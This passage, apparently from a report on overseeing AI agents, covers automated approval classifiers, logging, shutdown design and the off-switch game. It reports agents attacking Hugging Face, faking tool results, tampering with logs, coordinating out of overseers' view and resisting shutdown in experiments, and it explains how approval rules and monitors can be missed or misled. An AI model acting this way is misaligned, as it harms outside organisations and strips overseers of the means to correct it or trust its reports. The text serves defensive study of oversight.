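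Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. With auto mode, 62.7 per cent of the tasks ended in harm. When Caper replaced the classifier inside Claude Code, the rate fell to 6.9 per cent, and Caper blocked only 2 per cent of otherwise identical tasks with harmless tools. Asking a model to predict the effects also reduced harm, but it blocked 61.8 per cent of the harmless versions because the predictions left the model uncertain. The 62.7 per cent figure isn't quite auto mode's own rate, since the researchers ran it with an OpenAI model as the classifier and another company's model as the agent.

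Caper seems to be an improvement for commands that change files, but it can't rehearse a payment, for the same reason that a backup can't undo one.

### Codex's Auto-review

OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, has a similar feature called Auto-review, but Codex relies more on limiting the agent's access. It works in a sandbox, an isolated area where the harness restricts its access to files and the network. A second agent reviews an action only if it would go beyond those limits. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the limits don't change.

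*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no review. The automated reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the seven refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Under manual approval, the user would have had to review all 720 requests.

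OpenAI's reviewer receives the agent's visible messages and the results of its tool calls, but not its hidden reasoning. It could therefore compare the £42,000 payment with the £4,200 invoice. It would also read anything a fraudster had written on the invoice, a risk that Anthropic's design avoids. That risk may be manageable, because Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer refused 99.3 per cent of synthetic cases involving planted instructions to leak data or run hostile code. They also found during testing that people could mislead it into approving commands.

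OpenAI's reviewer refused 90.3 per cent of overeager actions in testing. That is higher than auto mode's 83 per cent, but the two companies used different cases, and OpenAI's were synthetic. The reviewer also approved 99.1 per cent of real requests, a figure that is harder to interpret because users had already approved those requests. If users approve nearly everything without reading it, a reviewer that agrees with them isn't necessarily right.

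The sandbox protects what is outside it, but Codex can still delete the project's own files inside it without a review. Wu and colleagues left Codex out of their comparison because most of the harms in their tests would never have reached its reviewer. *Running Codex safely* describes how OpenAI pairs the reviewer with network rules that allow expected destinations and require approval for unfamiliar ones.

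### Is a person still in the loop?

When a classifier approves an action, no human is in the loop. The office manager could still be on the loop if she watched the agent. But *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving company, who started an agent at 10 pm and found that it had worked until 5 am. If nobody was watching during those hours, the agent had no human on the loop either.

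Defenders of automated approval can answer that stopping dangerous commands matters more than whether a check counts as human approval. A tester who approves a dangerous command without reading it meets the definition but doesn't protect anyone. The classifier stopped far more of the same commands than the testers did, and it works from the user's own words, so her wishes still limit the agent. She can also give more thought to each of the three questions that reach her than she could to each of 720. I find the argument about results persuasive for routine programming, where the alternative is often a person clicking "yes" all day or turning the prompts off.

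The case for automated approval is less persuasive when the mistake concerns what the user wanted. The user knows whether "clean up the PR" included a force-push, but the classifier has to infer it. Wrong inferences of this kind caused most of the misses Anthropic examined, so the check is weakest at a judgment the user is best placed to make.

The classifier may also make the same mistakes as the agent. Auto mode's classifier is usually Claude Sonnet 5, and the agent it reviews is also a Claude model. If Sonnet 5 isn't available, the session's own model can take over, according to the documentation. If the agent mistakes a vague sentence for permission, the classifier may do the same. Shared errors could explain why the classifier misses real overeager actions at a higher rate than synthetic leaks, although the two sets differ in other ways and one of them is small.

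Using an unrelated model as an extra reviewer might help, but it can also block legitimate requests. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, tested models on 1,215 access requests with known correct answers. The best model wrongly approved one request. Adding a reviewer from another company removed that error but also rejected 171 legitimate requests that the first model had allowed. On a separate set of cases, one model gave no usable answer about three-quarters of the time when asked for a structured explanation. The harness blocked those actions, so a company that counts only blocked actions could mistake failed reviews for successful refusals.

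False positives alone could explain a figure that Anthropic presents as evidence that auto mode's check is "doing real work". About 10 per cent of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company that uses auto mode, included a refusal. At a false positive rate of 0.4 per cent, a session of 25 harmless actions has nearly a 10 per cent chance of at least one refusal.

Most of the favourable evidence comes from the vendors of these products or from testers they hired. The vendors have been fairly open about weaknesses, as with Anthropic's unflattering 17 per cent figure, but they chose the test cases. They also decide what the check blocks, and can change it. In March, Anthropic listed pushing code directly to a project's main branch among the blocked actions. The current documentation allows it by default. A customer relying on the block would have to notice the change and write its own rule.

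Automated approval makes responsibility harder to assign. If the manager approves a forged invoice herself, people can argue about whether she should have caught it, but if a classifier approves the payment, she may never have seen it. The vendor warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety", and Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto, told Vorwerck that "you're still responsible for what happens". He may be right, but that is a lot to expect of someone who was asleep at the time and could not intervene.

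### Review by exception

Anthropic has advised people to review high-stakes infrastructure changes themselves since the March post, which says that auto mode is not "a drop-in replacement for careful human review" of such changes. The post adds that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who already reads every request carefully.

Some of the customers whom Vorwerck interviewed already work this way. Kunsman turns off auto mode when he changes live infrastructure and checks each tool call himself. The Nuro engineer uses auto mode for all his own programming, but reads the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. At Garner Health, a manager set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers for a promotional article, so they may not be typical. But their exceptions fit the tests for high-stakes actions, because the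 actions are hard to undo or affect someone who didn't agree to them.

The bookkeeping company could do the same, with a classifier handling approvals for reading, matching and drafting while the manager approves each payment. She would need a rule in the harness that always requires her approval for payments, which the harness applies before the classifier sees the action. Telling the agent "don't pay anyone until I've checked" is less reliable. Auto mode's classifier treats that instruction as a reason to block, but it rereads the conversation each time, and compaction can remove the instruction, as it removed Summer Yue's. The documentation recommends a rule for anyone who needs a hard guarantee.

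A rule applies only when it matches the action. Claude Code's rules check the text of a command. According to its documentation, when the agent is in a mode where it writes code that calls its tools, it can run commands in forms the rules don't match. Because the rules can miss a command, the company still needs separate credentials for drafting and releasing payments.

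## Making an AI system's actions visible

When an approval rule misses a command, the agent runs it without prompting anyone for approval. The office manager can then find out what happened only if somebody checks the records. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had records of what its agents had done to other people's systems in two cases, but took days to notice in one and weeks in the other.

### What observability means

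The engineer Rudolf Kálmán introduced the term "observable" in control theory, the mathematics of steering machines, around 1960. A system is observable if someone can work out its internal state by watching only its outputs for a while.

Suppose a train moves at a steady speed *v* from a starting position *p*, and an instrument takes a reading every second. If the instrument measures position, the first two readings are *p* and *p* + *v*, and their difference is the speed. If it measures speed, every reading is *v*, and no number of readings would be enough to work out *p*, because two trains a hundred miles apart could be moving at the same speed.

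Nobody can recover the whole internal state of a large language model from the text it produces. For AI agents, observability therefore means, more loosely, that people can tell what the system is doing and why. But the train suggests a test. If two histories that the company would treat differently leave the same record, the record is missing something. A record that reads "Paid £4,200 to the roofer" is the same whether the manager approved the payment, a standing rule allowed it, or the agent bypassed the payment tool.

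Logging only means recording events, and a log with a million lines can fail this test just as the speedometer does. An explanation is an account of why something happened, and it may be wrong, as with the Replit agent's claim to have "panicked". Published documentation, such as a system card, describes how a model behaved in its developer's tests, not what the manager's agent did on Tuesday.

### A record of one payment

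The test also shows what a record should contain, because each entry is there to separate histories that would otherwise look alike. Here is an invented record for the bookkeeping agent:

| Entry | Example | What it separates |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Office manager, 2 June, 10:15: "pay this month's suppliers" | A payment within her request from one that nobody asked for |
| Who acted, and for whom | Bookkeeping agent, version 12, for the office manager | This agent from another one using the same login |
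| Permissions in force | Can draft any payment; can release up to £5,000 with approval | A broken rule from a rule that was too loose |
| Tool call | Release £4,200 to Hill Roofing, account ending 4471, invoice 1187 | The right amount from one with an extra zero |
| Approval | Office manager, 10:41, after seeing the amount, account and invoice; her ninth request that day | Her decision from that of a classifier or a standing rule |
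| Result | The bank accepted the payment at 10:42 and returned a reference number | A completed payment from an attempted one |
| What changed | Balance down £4,200; invoice 1187 now shows as paid | The intended effect from a side effect |

The permissions entry would have helped in the Kiro case, where Amazon blamed a role with broader access than expected. The approval entry includes what the manager saw and how many requests she had already answered, so anyone who blames her for a mistake can see the conditions she worked under. If a classifier approved the payment, the entry should record which version of the classifier's rules applied, because vendors change them.

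The harness should also record refused and blocked calls. If an agent tries five times to pay an account the harness has blocked, no payment goes through, but the manager would want to know about the attempts.

### Watching, alerting and auditing

People need this information at different times. A manager watching a payment run needs a live view of the current step and the payments waiting for her. At 3 am, when nobody is watching the live view, an alert has to wake someone and give them enough information to decide what to do. An accountant examining the books in December needs a complete, searchable record, including actions that nobody found suspicious at the time.

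When harm builds up over many actions, the loss depends on how soon somebody notices and stops the agent. If an agent causes *h* pounds of harm an hour and somebody stops it after *t* hours, the loss is roughly *h* × *t*. Suppose the bookkeeping agent is paying fifty forged invoices for £4,200 each, one every ten minutes. An audit at the end of the month would find £210,000 missing. If an alert led somebody to stop the agent after half an hour, the loss would be three payments, or £12,600.

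### Twelve days in July

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, without many of the safeguards it uses in its products. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, and took no payment from OpenAI.

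OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report that OpenAI published with it make it possible to follow who noticed what:

| Date | What somebody noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal OpenAI team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have | The leaders who handled the July outage did not grasp the board's significance |
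| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a test whose agents were using the board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Another alert followed an outage | OpenAI took the affected service offline and later rebuilt it, which also cleared the messages; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an attack | The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data |
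| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI investigated and began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company | Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack |

OpenAI therefore linked the attack to its own agents twelve days after the new message board appeared, and nine days after the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers. As Perez notes, Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, says the last exchange is his favourite detail because OpenAI discovered its role while asking for help with what looked like a separate problem. Hugging Face also told OpenAI that it had found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. Each company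 had part of the answer, and sharing what they knew was enough to identify the source of the attack.

Missing data doesn't explain most of the delay. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In May, the people who saw the behaviour were different from those who later had to respond to it. In June, staff who could have recommended stopping the test received the alert but misjudged it. In early July, responders fixed a security problem without recognising that agents were working together.

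OpenAI already used automated monitors to check the reasoning of models in many training runs and in most of its internal programming work, but not in these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but an attack is easier to detect after studying it, and OpenAI used hindsight to improve the monitors for its review. Paging someone also doesn't guarantee a response, as the June alert showed.

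In June, a test continued because nobody thought it necessary to stop. OpenAI now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

### Eighty-three days in Australia

The second case concerns Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from emails and texts that the government tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent that had been researching medical spending obtained non-public data from a Medicare statistics portal. According to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*, the government said the portal held aggregated statistics rather than individual patients' records.

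OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. The agency noticed the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to Sam Altman about the delay. OpenAI said that its models had taken unintended actions and that it was cooperating with the investigation.

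OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the incident and at least another 29 to report it, a total of 83. Better monitoring could shorten only the first delay. To shorten the second, a company has to decide beforehand who will tell an affected outsider, how soon, and through which address or phone number. Companies can easily neglect this because people usually design observability for the agent's owner. In both cases, the organisations harmed had no access to OpenAI's records. With a record of every outside system an agent touched, the owner would at least know whom to contact.

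Both cases involved internal research with reduced safeguards, so they are weak evidence of how often customers' agents do such things. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise systems in these tests could fall more than a hundredfold with the harness and instructions it uses for ChatGPT. The cases are better evidence of how slowly people notice such actions. OpenAI has a security team and automated alerts, while the bookkeeping company has far less activity to watch but probably nobody on call.

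### Records the agent can't rewrite

An agent that can edit its own record can hide a mistake or a theft, and the July agents tried to do this. Many had cheated to get answers and wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check their transcripts for cheating. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20 per cent of the agents they studied expressed a clear interest in tampering.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a shorter summary of the same work, reports that more than 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained false tool results. The agents appeared to run one command while running another. The examples the investigators saw were small tests and easy to spot, and the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people. Agents also altered some logs they could reach, but OpenAI's transcripts did not come from those logs.

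OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its monitors and graders ultimately see. That is hard to reconcile with false results in 7 per cent of transcripts, unless OpenAI means that no agent edited a log after the system had stored it. In that case, the harness could have accurately stored results that were already false.

The harness should therefore send each entry to a separate store where the agent has no permission to change or delete anything. It should also take important facts from a source the agent doesn't control. If the payment tool runs on a computer that the agent can alter, its message "paid £4,200 to Hill Roofing" is weak evidence, and the company should compare it with the bank's own statement.

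The credentials for the monitoring system need similar protection. According to Axios, OpenAI's agents were able to read 956 stored secrets in July, including credentials for the sensors of the company's security monitoring tool.

The incident also shows why a record needs to identify the agent and the approver. OpenAI had given many agents the same login to the service where the message board appeared, so an entry naming only that login could not show which agent had acted. The agents also were not always working for the person who had started them. The investigators randomly sampled 30 agents and found that nine had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent.

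In another exchange, an agent had doubts about running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. A second agent then posted "GO", and the first treated this as authorisation. An approval entry based on the first agent's own report would have shown the action as approved. The entry therefore has to come from the harness's stored decision, which names the person who made it.

### More than anyone can read

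Reading 70,000 messages at ten seconds each would take about 194 hours, or nearly five working weeks. The agents produced them in about five days, and that count excludes their reasoning and commands. Mitchell and colleagues point out that such material is dense and scattered across components that can change or disappear. They argue that even a simple question, such as why an agent chose a particular tool, can be impossible to answer in practice.

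The usual reply is that nobody has to read everything. The bookkeeping agent makes perhaps 40 payments a month, so a list of its high-stakes actions fits on a page, and the manager can look up the details of any that seem odd. For larger systems, software can check what people don't read and raise alerts.

Volume is a problem for automated reading too. At OpenAI's scale, a monitor that wrongly flagged one harmless run in a million would still raise 1,000 false alarms per billion runs. People who answer false alarms all day will start dismissing real ones, much as they do with approval prompts. Classifiers also confuse categories. When Wijk and colleagues used one to sort the messages, they found it especially unreliable at distinguishing attempts to trick the scorer from attempts to tamper with logs.

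A better display might help people catch errors, but the study of blood-disease diagnoses suggested that adding the model's reasoning may not. A company can test its own display with planted errors. It could show half its reviewers the full transcript and the other half a one-page summary with links to the evidence, then count how many errors each group finds and how long they take.

### Reading the agent's reasoning

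Many models write out their reasoning before they act, in text known as a chain of thought. A monitor, usually another model, can read this text for signs of trouble that don't yet appear in the agent's actions. For example, it might catch the bookkeeping agent planning to split a £12,000 payment into three to get under the £5,000 limit.

The July agents wrote plenty that such a monitor could detect. One wrote that the attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", and others described in detail their plans to fake transcripts. OpenAI calls the models "highly explicit" about these attempts.

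But there are good reasons not to rely on this. Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that an agent's stated reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions, and that agents sometimes conceal failures in their reports. The July agents may also have been candid partly because they were trying to fool a scorer that they thought would read only their actions. One agent wondered whether its thoughts were logged. If developers train models to avoid reasoning that sets off a monitor, the models might learn to write blander reasoning without changing their actions.

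The problem could also grow as models change. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that monitorability, or how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from what a model writes and does, had decreased in GPT-6 Astra. This is worrying because OpenAI was extending monitoring to more of its work.

Stated reasoning is still worth monitoring, as long as people treat it as one-sided evidence. Somebody should investigate if an agent writes that it is about to do something unauthorised, but its claim that a payment is routine proves very little. This is consistent with Anthropic's decision to hide the agent's explanations from auto mode's classifier.

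### Privacy and cost

A full log of what an agent reads creates a second copy of that information. If the bookkeeping agent opens the payroll, a harness that stores every tool result will put everyone's salary in the log. If the agent types a password, the log will contain that too. The log also shows how quickly the manager works and which requests she refuses, so it raises the same worry about workplace surveillance as planted errors do.

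The harness can reduce these risks by removing passwords before it stores anything. It can also record which payroll file the agent opened, and a digital fingerprint of its contents, without copying the salaries. Someone can later use the fingerprint to check whether the file has changed. The company can restrict who sees the full record and set a date for deleting it. But a company that deletes its records after a week can't review old runs, which is how the Medicare case came to light.

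Storing records is usually cheap, and most of the cost comes from reading them. OpenAI says it is spending significantly more computing power on monitoring its models' reasoning. It now requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol is trained or tested with tools, and whenever a model in Astra's class has tools.

The bookkeeping company could make a similar distinction by checking every payment against the bank statement and sampling a few of the drafts. If this takes the manager half an hour a month at £30 an hour, it costs £15 a month. By the earlier estimate, finding the forged invoices after three payments instead of fifty would save £197,400, but a monthly check would be too slow to find them that early. The company would also need an alert for events such as several suppliers changing their bank details in one morning, and somebody who knows what to do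 when it arrives.

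## Building an off switch that works

Suppose an alert tells the office manager that three suppliers have changed their bank details this morning. The bookkeeping agent has already paid one of them, and 49 payments are waiting. If she closes the chat window, the agent will probably carry on, because it runs on another server. If she types "stop", she is relying on the agent to obey, which didn't work for Summer Yue. She needs a control that works whatever the agent does, and to know exactly what that control stops.

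### Five kinds of stop

People use "switching off" for several different things:

| Kind of stop | What it does to the payment run | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | The agent keeps its place and waits until somebody resumes it | Something looks odd and the manager wants to check |
| Halting | The run ends, and somebody has to start a new one | She no longer trusts the run |
| Revoking access | The bank rejects the agent's credentials, even if the agent is still running | She isn't sure that every copy of the agent has stopped |
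| Undoing effects | Somebody recalls a payment or restores a changed record | The harm has already happened |
| Disabling a feature | The agent still reads invoices and drafts payments but can't release them | The problem affects one tool |

Halting the agent does not undo a payment it has already sent. Revoking its bank access protects the account, but the agent can still email suppliers. Disabling the tool that releases payments is often the best choice, because the company loses only the dangerous part of the product and the manager can release urgent payments herself.

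In May 2026 Singapore convened AI companies, government safety institutes and academics, who agreed on principles for managing agents. Under their principle of interruptibility, people can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and the agent can't tamper with the controls. They recommend matching the response to the severity of the problem, whether that means slowing the agent down, isolating it or ending it. They also want whoever controls the agent's environment to reverse its effects when necessary.

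This standard is demanding, and payments cannot fully meet it because nobody can reliably reverse a transfer to a fraudster. Redirecting, which means telling the agent to do something else, is also weaker than the other measures because it depends on the agent following the new instruction.

### The safe state

Engineers who design machinery have long distinguished between an abrupt stop and an orderly one. Perez quotes the categories in an international standard for machines' electrical equipment. A category 0 stop removes the power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under control and then removes the power. (There is also a category 2, a controlled stop that leaves the power on, which is close to pausing.)

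Cutting the power immediately is the obvious choice for a machine that has caught somebody's sleeve. In a chemical plant, it can cause the explosion or leak that the operator wanted to prevent, because the running process may be keeping heat and pressure under control. Plants therefore have a written shutdown sequence that ends in a safe state, in which the stopped system does no further harm, including harm from work left half done.

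The bookkeeping agent is in a safe state when no payment can leave the account, every payment is known to be sent, cancelled or not started, the records are intact, and a person knows which suppliers are still waiting for money.

Killing the agent's program is the software version of a category 0 stop, but it may leave the company's records wrong. Suppose the bank accepts a £4,200 payment and the program dies before the harness records it. The company's books still show the invoice as unpaid, so somebody may pay it again. One remedy is to give each payment a unique reference and have the bank refuse a second payment with the same reference. The company can then stop the agent abruptly without risking a duplicate payment.

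The company should prepare for cases where an orderly stop isn't possible. The harness may have crashed, or the agent may be releasing payments so fast that waiting another minute would cost more than cleaning up after an abrupt stop. Perez notes that in a common plant design, a loss of power or signal automatically moves the process towards its safe state. The company could copy this by making the credentials for releasing payments expire every ten minutes unless the harness renews them, and having the harness check for a stop order before each renewal. If the harness fails, payments will soon stop without human action. The drawback is that an ordinary network fault will also delay genuine payments.

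The EU's AI Act requires that a high-risk system be able to halt in a "safe state", but as Perez points out, it doesn't define the term or explain how to reach that state. For a payment agent, somebody has to write the sequence of steps that gets it there.

### Stopping the bookkeeping agent

When the manager presses the button, the following should happen, mostly without her:

1. The harness blocks new tool calls. This takes effect at once, and any call that the agent makes from now on goes into the record without running.
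2. The harness cancels queued payments. If the bank already holds instructions to send 20 payments at 5 pm, it will send them whether or not the agent still exists.
3. The bank revokes the agent's credentials. This covers any copy of the agent that the harness can't reach.
4. The harness stops sub-agents and scheduled jobs. The agent may have given some invoices to a second agent, or set up a job that retries failed payments at midnight. The harness needs its own list of these, because the agent's account of what it started may be incomplete.
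5. The harness prevents a restart. Many servers automatically restart a program that dies, which is useful for a website and dangerous here. The harness should store a "stopped" setting where the agent can't change it, and check it before starting any run.
6. The manager checks what already happened. She compares the record with the bank's statement and phones the bank about the payment to the changed account. She also preserves the logs.
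7. A person takes over the work. Somebody gets the list of unpaid invoices with their due dates, and confirms new bank details by phoning each supplier on a number the company already had.
8. The manager and the owner set conditions for restarting. They might require an explanation of what went wrong, new credentials, and a tested rule that holds any payment to recently changed bank details.

The order of the second and third steps matters most. If the harness uses the same login to make and cancel payments, revoking it first leaves the company unable to cancel any. With a separate login that can cancel payments but not make them, the company could revoke the agent's credentials immediately. If those credentials may have been stolen, the company should revoke them first even if it then can't cancel payments.

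Step 5 is easy to forget, but without it the switch only pauses the agent. The approval principle requires that people can keep the agent halted, so a switch that lasts only until the server's next automatic restart doesn't satisfy it.

### Where to put the switch, and who may press it

Perez lists six places where somebody could halt a running agent: the model, the connections to tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the chips, and the power supply. Different organisations usually control them, and none is enough alone. If the model's provider cuts it off, tool calls already sent may still take effect. If the cloud company shuts down the program's server, someone can start the program on another. Cutting the electricity may destroy the logs.

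For the bookkeeping company, the best place for the off switch is the connection to the bank. Every payment has to pass through that connection, and the company can block it without asking an AI developer for help. A business whose agent uses fifty outside services has a harder job, since closing one connection may lead the agent to try another.

Wherever the switch is, it has to work without the agent's cooperation. The principles agreed in Singapore call for stop controls to be system-level privileges outside the agent's reasoning. An agent that obeys every message containing "stop" would also be unsafe. Perez describes a case in which a stranger gave himself the same display name as an agent's owner. The agent then obeyed his orders to shut down, delete its files and transfer its administrator's rights.

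Attackers can target the off switch itself. In 2017 investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware designed to reprogram the controllers that would bring the plant to a safe state. According to Perez, they discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. The company should therefore protect the login for its off switch at least as well as its bank login.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on agents on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions. According to CIR Magazine's *NCSC: AI agents need emergency shutdown safeguard*, organisations should be able to rapidly "pull the plug" if an agent behaves unexpectedly. DIGIT reports that the NCSC also wants them to identify red lines the agent must not cross and tell it when to stop and seek approval. The advice is sensible but fairly general,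 and Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* says that formal guidance will eventually replace it.

Earlier NCSC guidance was more specific about responsibility. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that teams must decide before deployment who owns the system, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it.

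A refinery rule is a useful model for the last of these. After a fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, in 2012, the state required employers to let any employee recommend a shutdown on safety grounds, and to authorize the qualified operator in charge of a unit to order one. The bookkeeping company could go further and let anyone in the office pause the payments, because pausing its agent is much safer than stopping a refinery. If an apprentice paused the run by mistake, it would delay the payments by a few minutes. Only the manager and the owner together could restart them.

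### Would an agent leave the switch alone?

An external switch is also useful because a capable agent might have a reason to interfere with an internal one, even without a survival instinct. An agent told to pay suppliers can't pay them when it is off, so if its only goal is to get the invoices paid, being switched off counts as a failure.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines what kind of machine would have an incentive to keep its off switch working. In the game, a robot can act immediately, bypassing the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is uncertain what that is.

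Let *U* be the action's value to the human, with being switched off worth 0. The robot doesn't know *U*, but it has a probability for each possible value, and E[...] means the average over those possibilities. Acting is worth E[*U*]. If the robot waits, a rational human allows the action when *U* is positive and switches the robot off when *U* is negative. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(*U*, 0)], and

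E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0).

The proof is that max(*U*, 0) is always at least as large as both *U* and 0, so its average is at least as large as both E[*U*] and 0. The robot therefore never loses by waiting, and it strictly gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad.

Suppose the bookkeeping agent is 99.5 per cent sure that an invoice is genuine. Paying a genuine invoice is worth £50 to the company, and paying a forged one loses £4,200. Paying at once is worth 0.995 × £50 − 0.005 × £4,200 = £28.75 on average. Waiting for a manager who never makes mistakes is worth 0.995 × £50 = £49.75, because she blocks the forgeries and nothing else. An agent whose goal was to do what is best for the company would wait.

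### When the person makes mistakes

The result depends heavily on how often the human is right. Suppose the manager never blocks a genuine invoice but catches only 13.6 per cent of forged ones, the rate at which Anthropic's paid testers refused dangerous commands. Waiting is then worth about £31.61, slightly more than the £28.75 from paying at once, so the agent should still wait. If she also blocks one genuine payment in ten by mistake, waiting is worth only about £26.63, and an agent that cared only about the company's money would have a reason to bypass her. In this example, it would have that reason once she wrongly blocked more than about 6 per cent of genuine payments.

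Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed a human who makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake. They assumed that the robot's beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². Let *π*(*U*) be the probability that the human allows an action of value *U*, and let *C* be the event that she overrules what the robot thinks best. The robot's gain from waiting, compared with its better alternative, is

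Δ = *σ*² × E[*π*′(*U*)] − |*μ*| × Pr(*C*),

where *π*′(*U*) measures how quickly she becomes more willing to allow an action as its value rises. The first term is the benefit of her judgement, which is larger when the robot is more uncertain and when she responds more to the action's real value. The second is what her interventions would cost if they were random, like lightning striking the robot. The robot should wait only if the first term is at least as large as the second.

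They illustrate this with a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows fairly well what it should do, and the toddler has no idea when it ought to stop, so giving him an off switch would be irresponsible. This seems right, but the reasoning is uncomfortable when a machine applies it to adults, because an overconfident agent may treat a competent manager like the toddler.

Making the agent very unsure of itself isn't a solution either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that beyond a certain point, extra uncertainty makes the agent more willing to wait but less useful, and that the loss of usefulness is greater when it has more actions to choose from.

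Later work has relaxed some of the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows for any beliefs and any kind of human error, and reduces the robot's choice to five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) objects that the 2017 version represents an irrational person as someone trying to get the worst outcome, which few people who make mistakes are doing.

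A more serious complication is that the human may simply not know what the agent knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give an example about deleting files. The user's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The agent has code written for one version or the other, also with equal probability, and only the agent knows which. Running the code has these values:

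| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 (nothing gets deleted) | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the user has to decide without knowing which code it has. She should refuse on version 1.0, where the average value is −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it is +2. The four cases are equally likely, so always asking is worth (0 + 0 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1 on average.

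The agent can do better by asking only about the version 2.0 code and running the version 1.0 code without asking, since the worst that version 1.0 can do is fail harmlessly. This policy is worth (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75 on average. So the best agent in this game sometimes acts without asking the user, even when she is perfectly rational.

One remedy is for the agent to tell her which code it has. Garber and colleagues prove that if the agent can communicate everything it observes, the human can safely make every decision. But they also show that the best agent may defer less often when it can communicate only some of what it observes, or when the human is given more information. An approval window that shows more facts is still a good idea, but these results don't guarantee that the agent will use it more often.

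All these results describe an idealised agent that has the same goals as its user and calculates correctly. Nobody has shown that the model inside the bookkeeping agent works like that. Perez reviews controlled experiments, including one published in September 2025 and revised in January 2026, in which some models interfered with attempts to shut them down. Because the set-ups were artificial, the experiments can't show how common this is in ordinary use.

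Some proposals build the willingness to stop into the agent. Perez describes an unusual one from the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, who suggests giving an agent the main goal of being switched off. A weak agent can't achieve this, so it does the useful work it has been given as a second goal. An agent strong enough to escape its controls would switch itself off instead. This would protect people only if developers responded by not building anything stronger, which they might not do.

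If an agent can't access the credentials, the "stopped" setting or the list of scheduled jobs, the manager can stop its payments whether or not it wants to be stoppable. For now, then, a company doesn't need to settle what its agent wants. But this protection depends on the company's security, so it becomes less reliable as agents get better at breaking into systems, as OpenAI's agents did with Hugging Face.

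### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez tried to measure how often people stop AI systems that cause harm. He took 1,480 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, and used 80 to develop his method. Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classified the other 1,400 under rules he had fixed in advance. He then resolved their disagreements by a set procedure and removed 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental to the harm.

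In 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents (about 80 per cent), nothing stopped the system while it was causing harm. Of the other 241, 76 were stopped by private decisions, such as a company withdrawing its product. Government agencies ordered 58 of the stops and courts 41, and in 34 cases a platform or cloud provider cut the system off. Only 32 stops came from a technical mechanism inside the system, which is what most people imagine a "kill switch" to be.

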